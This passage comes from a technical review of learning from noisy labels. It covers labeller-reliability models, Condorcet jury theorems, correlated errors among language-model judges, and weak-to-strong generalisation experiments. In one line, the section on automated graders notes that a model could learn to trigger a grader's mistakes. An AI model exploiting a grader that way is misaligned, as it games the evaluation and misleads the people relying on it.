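where $\pi_i$ is the share of examples in class $i$ and $T^{(k)}$ is the labeller's matrix. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are right 60% of the time. Ann says "dog" and the other two say "cat". The score for "dog" is proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the score for "cat" to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the picture shows a dog with probability 0.8, despite the majority for "cat".

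Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the labellers make their mistakes independently. If Carl copies Ben, the model counts one opinion twice. It may also rate both as highly reliable because they often agree.

Guan and colleagues designed a network to model the differences between labellers. Their training set had 126,522 retinal photographs, each graded on a five-point scale by at least one of 54 doctors. The network has a shared body and 31 separate outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others combined. They trained each doctor's output only on the images that doctor graded. For a new image, the network predicts the grade each doctor would give and averages the predictions.

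In a second stage, the network learns how much weight to give each doctor. For each training image, it combines its predictions for the doctors who did not grade that image and adjusts their weights so that the combined prediction matches the grades from the doctors who did.

| Method | Error on the test images |
|---|---|
| One output, trained on the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| One output, trained on labels cleaned by a method like Dawid and Skene's | 23.74% |
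| 31 outputs, equal weights | 21.86% |
| 31 outputs, learned weights | 20.58% |

The full method removes about one error in seven. These figures are averages over ten training runs, measured against test labels that the specialists agreed on, so the gain is credible. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help. The weights depend on how well the doctors predict one another's opinions, so this method cannot correct a mistake that nearly all of them make.

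### Errors that no method can detect

Two different worlds can produce exactly the same training data:

- Poodles are dogs, and every labeller wrongly calls them cats.
- Poodles are cats, and every labeller is right.

A method that answers "dog" is right in the first world and wrong in the second, and nothing in the pictures or labels shows which world is real. Adding labellers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

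Partly random errors can be ambiguous too. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two classes in which 70% of the labels for some kind of input are positive. This could happen if the true class is always positive and labellers are wrong 30% of the time. It could also happen if the true class is positive with a probability of 0.7 and labellers are wrong on 10% of positive cases and 23.3% of negative ones.

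Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels per example are necessary and sufficient to settle such cases when the error rates can differ for every input. With two classes, there are three unknowns: the probability of the positive class and the two error rates. One label per example gives only one number, the share of positive labels. Two labels give two numbers, because the shares of examples with zero, one and two positive labels must add up to 100%. Three labels give three numbers, which matches the number of unknowns.

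The theorem requires each label to carry information about the true class. This condition fails if everyone labels every animal a cat. Even when the theorem applies, the model fits the data equally well with the class names swapped, so we must also assume that the labellers are usually right to know which class is which.

Similar examples can sometimes substitute for extra labellers. If a picture and its two nearest neighbours have the same true class and the same error rates, their three labels can be treated as three labels for one picture. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that neighbours share a true class more than 99% of the time when similarity is measured using a network trained on clean labels, and around 80% of the time using one trained on noisy labels. However, this does not correct consistent mislabelling of poodles, because a poodle's neighbours are other poodles with the same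 wrong label.

Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on accuracy. Suppose the noisy labels point to the wrong class for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. With $c$ classes, any method that uses only those labels will, in the worst case, have an error rate at least

$$\frac{c-1}{c}\,\varepsilon$$

above the best possible. For those inputs, it can do no better than guess among the classes. Ordinary training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit if it has enough data, so no correction can do much better in every case. Forward correction beat ordinary training so clearly at 60% noise because the true matrix is extra information that the labels do not contain.

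### What trusted labels add

A small set of trusted labels can show where the other labels are wrong. A trusted label of "dog" on a picture of a poodle shows that labellers who called it something else were wrong, and a network can apply the correction to similar pictures. But the trusted set must include examples of the mistake. If the mistake affects 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 examples misses it 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 misses it 5% of the time.

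Patrini and colleagues tested forward correction on Clothing1M, the set of clothing pictures from shopping websites. A network trained on a million noisy labels scored 68.9%, or 69.8% with forward correction. A network trained on 50,000 trusted labels scored 75.2%. When they trained the corrected network further on the trusted labels, it reached 80.4%, so the noisy labels were useful. They did not do the same with the uncorrected network, so we can't tell how much of the 80.4% is due to the correction.

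### Results on human labels

Loss correction helps much less with human errors than with the artificial ones it was designed for. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) compares nine training losses on CIFAR-100 with crowd workers' labels, 40% of which are wrong. Plain training reached 55.5% accuracy and forward correction 57.0%, while the paper's own method did best at 62.2%. These are each method's best scores at any point in training, and identifying them requires clean test labels.

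Methods that also learn from the pictures without their labels do better. Zhu and colleagues list published scores of 71.1% for DivideMix and 73.8% for the more recent ProMix on the same labels. On the set of human CIFAR-10 labels that is 40% wrong, DivideMix scored 92.6% and ProMix 96.3%, compared with 77.7% for Wei and colleagues' plain network. Zhu and colleagues point out that many published methods use settings chosen in advance for these benchmarks, so they may do less well on new data.

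In 2026, Mao and colleagues found that several methods that do well on artificial noise fell behind on Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with real labelling errors. They suggest this is because the methods were tuned to artificial errors. The comparison included their own method, which came first with 84.3% accuracy, so they had an interest in the result.

Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on frozen DINOv2 features without correcting for wrong labels. When trained on the human CIFAR-100 labels, it reached 83.2% accuracy, more than nine points above ProMix. The comparison is uneven because DINOv2 had already been trained on a huge collection of other images. On the CIFAR-10 labels that are 40% wrong, ProMix was slightly ahead, with 96.3% against 95.7%.

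## When does a majority of fallible sources get the right answer?

A majority of many fallible sources, whether people, documents or AI models, is almost certain to be right if each source is right more often than not and their errors are independent. If the sources share errors, extra votes help only up to a limit, and on some questions they make a wrong answer more likely. The mathematics comes from the study of juries and elections, and researchers now apply it to groups of language models.

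### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number of sources, $N$, answer a question with two options. Each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that most of them are right is

$$P_N = \sum_{k>N/2} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

which is the formula for neighbours' labels, with sources in place of neighbours. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if $p$ is above one half, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

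| Votes | Each source right 40% of the time | 51% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% | 75% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% | 97% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1,001 | almost 0% | 74% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

To see why the probability rises, add two sources to a group of $N = 2m+1$. They can change the result only if a single vote decided it. If the group was wrong by one vote, two right votes correct it, and if it was right by one vote, two wrong votes spoil it. The difference between these two probabilities is

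$$P_{N+2} - P_N = \binom{2m+1}{m}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. Going from one source to three, for instance, raises 60% to 64.8%. The approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of right votes settles at $p$, so if $p$ is above one half, the right answer eventually has a majority.

If sources are barely better than a coin toss, it takes a very large number of them for the majority to be reliable. The number required grows with the inverse square of the margin by which each source's accuracy exceeds one half, as it does with noisy labels. Sources that are right 51% of the time have a tenth of the margin of sources that are right 60% of the time, so it takes about 10,000 of them to match the accuracy of 101 of the better ones.

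If $p$ is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single source, by the same argument. When each source is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 sources is right only 2% of the time.

### Unequal sources and more than two options

Sources are rarely all equally good. In 1989, Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that as a group of independent sources grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if their average accuracy is above one half and 0 if it is below. Small groups can break this rule. In one of their examples, three sources are each right 80% of the time and two are always wrong. The average accuracy is only 48%, but the majority is right whenever the three good sources all are, which happens 51.2% of the time.

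Weak sources can also drag down a good one. In the earlier example of three labellers, Ann was right 90% of the time and Ben and Carl 60%. A majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, so it would be better to ask Ann alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the best rule for independent sources gives more weight to the more accurate ones. When both options are equally likely at the outset, the weight is

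$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Ann's vote gets a weight of 2.2 and the others get 0.4 each, so her vote always decides the answer. A source that is right 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.4, so the rule counts its vote for the opposite answer, making it just as useful as a source that is right 60% of the time. But using these weights requires knowing each source's accuracy.

When there are more than two options, as there often are with training labels, the right answer needs only the most votes, not a majority. List and Goodin proved in 2001 that the most common answer in a large group of independent sources is almost certainly right if each source is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. If each source has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer and 35% and 25% chances of choosing two wrong ones, the right answer gets the most votes about 97% of the time when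 there are 1,001 sources. If a wrong option is the most likely choice, that option almost always wins a large vote.

Sources can meet Condorcet's condition on average and still usually be wrong when one particular answer is true. The Stanford entry gives the example of a panel asked whether global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Experts will usually say no and be right, since a rise of exactly that size is unlikely. But when the answer is yes, most of them will be wrong, and a larger panel will make a wrong majority more likely.

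### Why sources make the same mistakes

Even if voters have never met and vote in secret, their errors can be correlated because they read the same misleading report or learned the same faulty method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correlation is usually positive, so if one source is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

The simplest kind of dependence is copying. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling Dependence in Simple and Indirect Majority Systems*, considered a group with an opinion leader whom every other member copies with some probability. Suppose everyone would be right 60% of the time when judging alone, and each follower copies the leader with probability $r$. When the leader is wrong, a follower is right with probability $(1-r)\times 0.6$, because the follower must ignore the leader and judge correctly. A large group can outvote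 a wrong leader only if this probability is above one half, which requires $r$ to be below one sixth. At $r = 0.15$, the majority of a very large group is almost always right. At $r = 0.2$, the majority almost always sides with the leader, so it is right about 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone.

Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) treats correlations between pairs of voters more generally, and shows that the majority vote of a large group can still be nearly certain to be right if the average correlation is low enough. Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) extends this result to other voting rules and to estimates of quantities. A suitable rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters (how much their votes vary together) becomes small as the group grows.

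Suppose 1,000 documents consist of 100 independent originals and nine exact copies of each. A vote among all 1,000 is only as accurate as a vote among the 100 originals. But each document shares its errors with only nine others, so the average correlation falls as the collection grows, and adding more originals with their copies still brings the vote closer to certainty. The result is different when one cause affects every source, because the correlation then doesn't fall as more sources are added.

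### When everyone sees the same evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyses shared evidence as a common cause of jurors' errors. In Condorcet's model, it is as if each juror inspected the crime scene separately and found a new clue. Real jurors all see the same evidence in court. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, that hair can mislead all of them.

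In their model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. Jurors interpret the evidence independently, and each is more likely than not to agree with an ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of the evidence but doesn't know the truth. The votes are independent once we know the evidence, but not if we know only the truth. For example, if we know that a defendant is guilty and that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty", we can infer that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably make the same mistake.

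As the jury grows, its majority verdict approaches the ideal observer's reading of the evidence. The majority's chance of being right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, and adding jurors can't raise it above that.

Suppose the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. A single juror is right 66% of the time, because $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. A majority of 11 is right 84% of the time, and this approaches 90% as the jury grows, because adding jurors corrects mistakes in reading the evidence but not mistakes in the evidence itself.

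The same limit applies to unanimous verdicts. If guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and 11 jurors who are each right 66% of the time all vote "guilty", Condorcet's model puts the probability of guilt at 99.9%. The shared-evidence model puts it at 90%, and even ten million unanimous jurors would not raise it further. Under this model, no jury vote could justify a conviction in a court that requires 95% certainty.

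Dietrich and List's argument depends on the evidence being fixed. If each doctor in a group runs a new test on a patient, each adds evidence, and the group can become more accurate than any one test. But according to the Stanford entry, even separate tests can share a cause of error, such as something in the patient's body that makes all of them unreliable.

### Easy and misleading questions

A similar limit appears whenever some questions mislead most sources. Suppose each source is right 75% of the time on 80% of questions and only 30% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is

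$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.66$$

Suppose also that the sources answer any given question independently. The majority of a large group is then almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones. As the number of sources grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches 80%. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the sources' average accuracy of 66% would instead give 100%.

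| Votes | Predicted from the 66% average | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 73% | 72% |
| 11 | 87% | 79% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 80% |

Voting still raises overall accuracy from 66% to 80%, but it lowers accuracy on the misleading questions. A single source gets 30% of them right, a vote of 11 gets 8%, and a vote of 101 gets almost none. The size of the majority also does little to identify these questions, because out of 100 votes, about 75 go to the right answer on an ordinary question and about 70 go to the wrong answer on a misleading one.

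Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a general version of the jury theorem in 2013, which the Stanford entry describes. It assumes two options, equally able voters, and votes that are independent given the circumstances. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability that they make each voter equally likely to be right or wrong. The Stanford entry argues that this conclusion is more realistic than certainty, and that we should doubt the assumptions of any theorem that predicts infallible crowds.

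### The effective number of votes

Correlated sources carry less information than the same number of independent ones. A common measure of the loss is the effective number of votes, which adapts a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. If $N$ equally accurate sources are each right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between the errors of two sources is $\rho$, the variance of the share of right votes is

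$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]$$

With independent sources, the part in brackets would be 1. The correlated group therefore has the same variance as a smaller independent group of size

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, 10 sources count as 3.6 independent sources, 100 as 4.8 and 1,000 as just under 5. The effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is 5 here, however many sources we add.

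This measure describes how much the vote count varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give a formula that makes the difference clear. If sources answer each question independently but some questions are harder than others, the correlation between their errors is

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

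where $p_k$ is the chance that a source gets question $k$ right and $\bar p$ is the average over all questions. In the example with misleading questions, $\rho$ is 0.14, so the effective number of votes can't exceed 7. Other mixtures of questions give the same average accuracy and the same correlation, but very different results.

| Accuracy of each source | Average accuracy | Correlation | Accuracy of an endless majority |
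|---|---|---|---|
| 87% on 42% of questions, 51% on the rest | 66% | 0.14 | 100% |
| 75% on 80% of questions, 30% on the rest | 66% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 84% on half of the questions, 48% on the rest | 66% | 0.14 | 50% |

The accuracy of a large vote depends on how many questions the sources get wrong more than half the time. In the last row, sources do slightly worse than a coin toss on the harder questions, so a large enough vote gets all of them wrong. Eleven votes would give 72% accuracy, and a very large group would do worse than a single source. In the first row, a large enough vote gets every question right, although the harder questions would take thousands of votes.

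### Shared errors among language models

Many developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and some combine several of these judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it.

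The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no panel, however large, could be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. The first five judges provided 1.96, and the other four added only 0.22.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9% of the time. Majority voting was barely more accurate than the best judge on this task and less accurate on three others.

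| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the instructions or changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made little difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Neither weighting the judges by accuracy nor using the Dawid and Skene method, which assumes independent errors, helped much. The best stable method recovered 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

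Some of the shared errors in the sentence tasks may not be errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, and the judges may have had good reasons to reject the most popular answer on those items. But ambiguity explains only part of the correlation, because the effective number was only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers.

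Human panels seem to be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three tasks with human annotations. The comparison slightly favours the humans because it uses ten labels against nine judges. It also treats all annotators as interchangeable and measures them against an answer that their own votes determined.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer, which matters most when there are more than two options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Such agreement removes the advantage the right answer has when errors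 are spread over several options.

The majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Some of the hardest questions suggest why the models got the same ones wrong. One depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data, and others referred to a document that the models didn't have. The models also often missed questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above".

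Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the group has the knowledge but voting fails to extract it. This figure is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right for 98.7% of questions.

Kohli reports that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

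Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models had to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on a hidden score, which combines a component common to all the models with one specific to each. If $\rho$ is now the correlation between these hidden scores, an endless majority of models with accuracy $p$ is wrong with probability

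$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Openly available models from different families had an average hidden correlation of about 0.6. For models that are right 80% of the time, the formula then gives an error rate of 14%, so an endless vote would remove less than a third of a single model's errors. These correlations aren't directly comparable with Kohli's, because the correlation between hidden scores is usually higher than the correlation between the right and wrong answers they produce.

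Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In Li and Hai's data, repeated answers from the same model had a median hidden correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers brought almost no improvement.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found much the same when they tested 13 small open models, taking votes among up to 30 answers from the same model. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single answer was right 34% of the time. At least one of 30 answers was right on 54% of the problems, but a vote among them did hardly better than a single answer. A vote among many answers converges on the model's most common answer to each question, so it corrects errors only where that answer is right. In this test, the models mostly had to answer before explaining their reasoning. Other researchers have reported larger gains from voting, although Fortuna and Bertalanič note that these gains can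 level off or reverse as the number of answers grows.

### Where voting still helps

These studies mostly compare the vote with the best single source, which people often can't identify in advance. In the Colombian test, the majority was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and about ten points above their average of 74.6%. Taking the vote would usually have been better than picking one of these models at random, but someone who had already tested them on similar questions would have done better to use the best one.

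Voting also works well when sources make many independent errors. The crowd workers who relabelled CIFAR-10 were individually right about 82% of the time, and the majority of three was right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 92% of the time, or slightly more if the errors were spread over several classes, so shared errors reduced accuracy only slightly in such a small group. Shared errors would matter more with 30 workers, because nearly all the remaining mistakes would be on pictures that mislead most people.

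When sources estimate a quantity, averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions. At a cattle fair in 1906, Francis Galton collected people's guesses of the weight of an ox, and the middle guess was within 0.8% of the true weight. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the sources share. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities and found that biases common to all of a model's answers made up about 87% of the squared error. Averaging many answers from one model therefore reduced the error by only about 6%. A group of five different models was more accurate than any of its members, presumably because their biases differed.

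A different voting threshold can help when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, if accepting a faulty program is worse than rejecting a good one, a committee should require more than a simple majority to accept a program. Li and Hai chose thresholds on half of their items and tested them on the other half. Accounting for how bad each kind of mistake is reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with simple majority voting. Also accounting for the measured correlations between the models' errors brought the total reduction to about 16%. Most of the reduction therefore came from weighting the mistakes, which doesn't require knowing how the models' errors are related.

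### How to make sources more independent

The most reliable way to make a majority more accurate is to add new evidence. A second doctor who examines the same blurred scan can correct the first doctor's misreading but can't recover what the scan doesn't show, which a different kind of test can reveal. In Dietrich and List's model, another reader of the same evidence reduces errors of interpretation, while new evidence can raise the limit on the majority's accuracy.

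Sources with different names or owners can still make many of the same errors. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different ones. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different developers. A panel with only the best judge from each developer was worth 1.9 votes, fewer than the full panel. Li and Hai also found no clear effect of model family on errors in accepting bad items, after allowing for ability and type of task. Using different models is still better than asking one model again, but the best way to find a useful combination is to measure which models fail on the same questions.

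Removing a source can make the majority more accurate. When Kohli took Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the panel, the majority's accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Gemini's errors closely matched those of two other judges, so it often added another vote for a mistake they had already made. Kohli estimates that halving the average correlation would raise the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5 and close about half of the gap between its actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The number of effective votes follows from the formula, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because it depends on which questions the judges would stop getting wrong.

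Without an answer key, people can look for correlated errors by checking whether sources disagree less often than independent sources would. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, and at least two of them dissent on about 61% of questions. A panel that disagrees much less often may have correlated errors, or its questions may be easy, so the comparison requires some knowledge of how hard the questions are.

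Discussion spreads both good arguments and mistakes, which makes people's votes more alike. The Stanford entry argues that it usually improves individual judgment enough to be worthwhile, although a group can follow a bad leader or share misleading evidence. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let models see other answers and revise their own, accuracy on the school mathematics problems rose by 26.5 points with one other participant and by 26.6 points with 29. They think much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering, because the first round had asked for an answer before any explanation.

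## Can a model surpass an automated teacher or grader whose mistakes follow a pattern?

A model can surpass an automated teacher if the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than the task. It can also surpass an automated grader, as long as it can't learn to trigger the grader's mistakes. In both cases, the kind of mistake usually matters more than how often mistakes occur.

When there is only one teacher, no other votes can correct its errors. A teacher model that always picks its most probable answer also makes the same mistake every time it sees the same input. A student with enough data could therefore, in principle, learn to reproduce all of the teacher's errors, but in practice students often don't.

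### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a weak model in place of the people. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task. This is the teacher.
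2. Let the teacher label new examples, and train a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do.

They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

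A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. In a small test with photographs, the teacher was 56.6% accurate. The student reached 64.2% when trained on the teacher's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, a value of 0.42.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

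| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language tasks | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but they also copied some errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right, which is possible only if the student matched some of the teacher's wrong answers. Larger students copied fewer errors, although they had more capacity to learn them.

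When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. It must have been learning the pattern of the teacher's errors, because networks memorise individual labels only after seeing the same examples many times. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

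Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that makes the student more confident in its own predictions, even where they differ from the teacher's. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped less when the two models were similar in size, and no method they tried worked on every task.

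### Labels with the same accuracy but different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the kind of error. They began with simple classifiers for science questions. A language model turned each question into a long list of numbers. The teacher could use only the first part of the list. The student could use all of it, so it could copy the teacher exactly by ignoring the rest.

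The student was hardly more accurate than this teacher and reproduced many of its errors. The researchers then made a second set of labels by flipping correct ones at random until they were only as accurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these was much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 numbers. The student trained on these was nearly as accurate as the teacher's original labels, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

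They next trained language models on six sets of labels for each task. Every set was as accurate as the weak model's labels, but the errors fell on different examples:

- the examples that the weak model got wrong
- examples chosen at random
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which a strong model, trained on correct labels, was least confident
- the examples that this strong model answered correctly with the most confidence

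The students' accuracy varied widely. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training. With the weak model's own errors, it often improved for a while and then fell as the students learned those errors. When the errors were on the longest examples, the students began copying them much sooner, presumably because length is easy to detect.

In an even more extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The student could then match every label by repeating one word. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the extra loss term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although that figure varied considerably between tasks.

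This result is a reason for caution about human supervision. Large language models learn a lot about how people write and reason, so they may copy people's errors more easily than a small model's. The main experiments may also have been unusually favourable because the students' pretraining text came from people who could do these tasks well. The test with photographs avoids this second problem because its students had learned from unlabelled pictures.

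### Why a student can correct its teacher

A student model can correct its teacher's mistake if fitting the wrong label would also cause errors on similar examples that are labeled correctly. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with film reviews. Their teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if it occurs less often.

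A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by ignoring the words the rule doesn't use. But a student that uses a pretrained model which represents texts with similar meanings in similar ways can't easily separate a favourable review that mentions a horrible villain, labelled "negative", from a review with much the same meaning that calls the villain incredible, labelled "positive". If most reviews like these have the correct label, the student will tend to label both positive.

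Lang and colleagues measure how well the correct labels can spread with a number $c$, called expansion. For any sufficiently large fraction $u$ of the correctly labelled reviews in a class, at least a fraction $cu$ of the mislabelled reviews in that class must be similar to a review in the correctly labelled group. Suppose $c$ is 0.85 and the student is right on 95% of the correctly labelled reviews. If it always gives similar reviews the same label, it is also right on at least about 81% of the mislabelled ones.

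They prove a limit on the student's error. For a student that treats similar inputs alike, and under some further conditions,

$$\text{student's error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate and $d$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher. With no expansion, the limit is simply $d+\alpha$, which is never better than the teacher. High expansion can bring it below $\alpha$. The test on real reviews shows both outcomes.

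| True class | Wrong labels from the rule | Estimated expansion | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. A tighter version of the formula gave limits of 5% and 37%, so it correctly indicated where to expect an improvement. But the expansion figures are rough estimates from a random search, and two classes in one dataset are a small test.

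A student can also learn to use a clue that its teacher can't. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a model in which some examples contain an easy clue, some a hard one and some both. Suppose the easy clue is a dog's face, the hard one is its tail, and the teacher recognises dogs only by their faces. The teacher correctly labels pictures that show both, and from these the student can learn to recognise a dog by its tail alone, where the teacher has to guess. This requires enough pictures with both clues. The paper also found that the benefit disappeared when the student was trained until it fitted all of the teacher's labels.

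Some students outperform their teacher because the teacher overfitted its training data. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that in a simple regression model, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) can let the student smooth out some of the teacher's errors. The student can't improve this way if the teacher's penalty was already optimal or too strong.

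### When the student's data differ from the teacher's

A student may fail to improve on its teacher if the two learn from different mixes of examples. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study this problem in data that contain misleading clues. For example, most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a weak model may partly rely on the background. The exceptions, such as cows in deserts, form the minority group.

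In a regression model, a student with enough data provably beats its teacher if the minority's share is the same in both training sets. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited data.

Results on four image datasets were consistent with this. When the researchers trained the teacher on data with few or no exceptions, giving the student a more balanced set of photographs reduced its advantage over the teacher. The teacher labels these photographs, and the ones added for balance are probably those it most often gets wrong. The result is surprising because balanced data usually help against misleading clues.

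Liu and colleagues retrained the student only on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises disagreement with the teacher less severely. This gave better results than ordinary training in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, the selection tended to remove minority examples from the student's data, which made their proportions closer to those in the teacher's data.

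### Learning when to trust the teacher

Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong, for example by keeping only those on which the teacher is most confident. But the teacher can be confident in wrong labels, and Burns and colleagues found that this filtering helped only when the labels were very inaccurate, around 60% correct.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead use the teacher's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Using questions with known answers, they train a small network to predict from these activations whether the teacher is right. The network then scores the teacher's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. The table compares this method with ordinary training on the teacher's labels and with training on the same number of correct labels.

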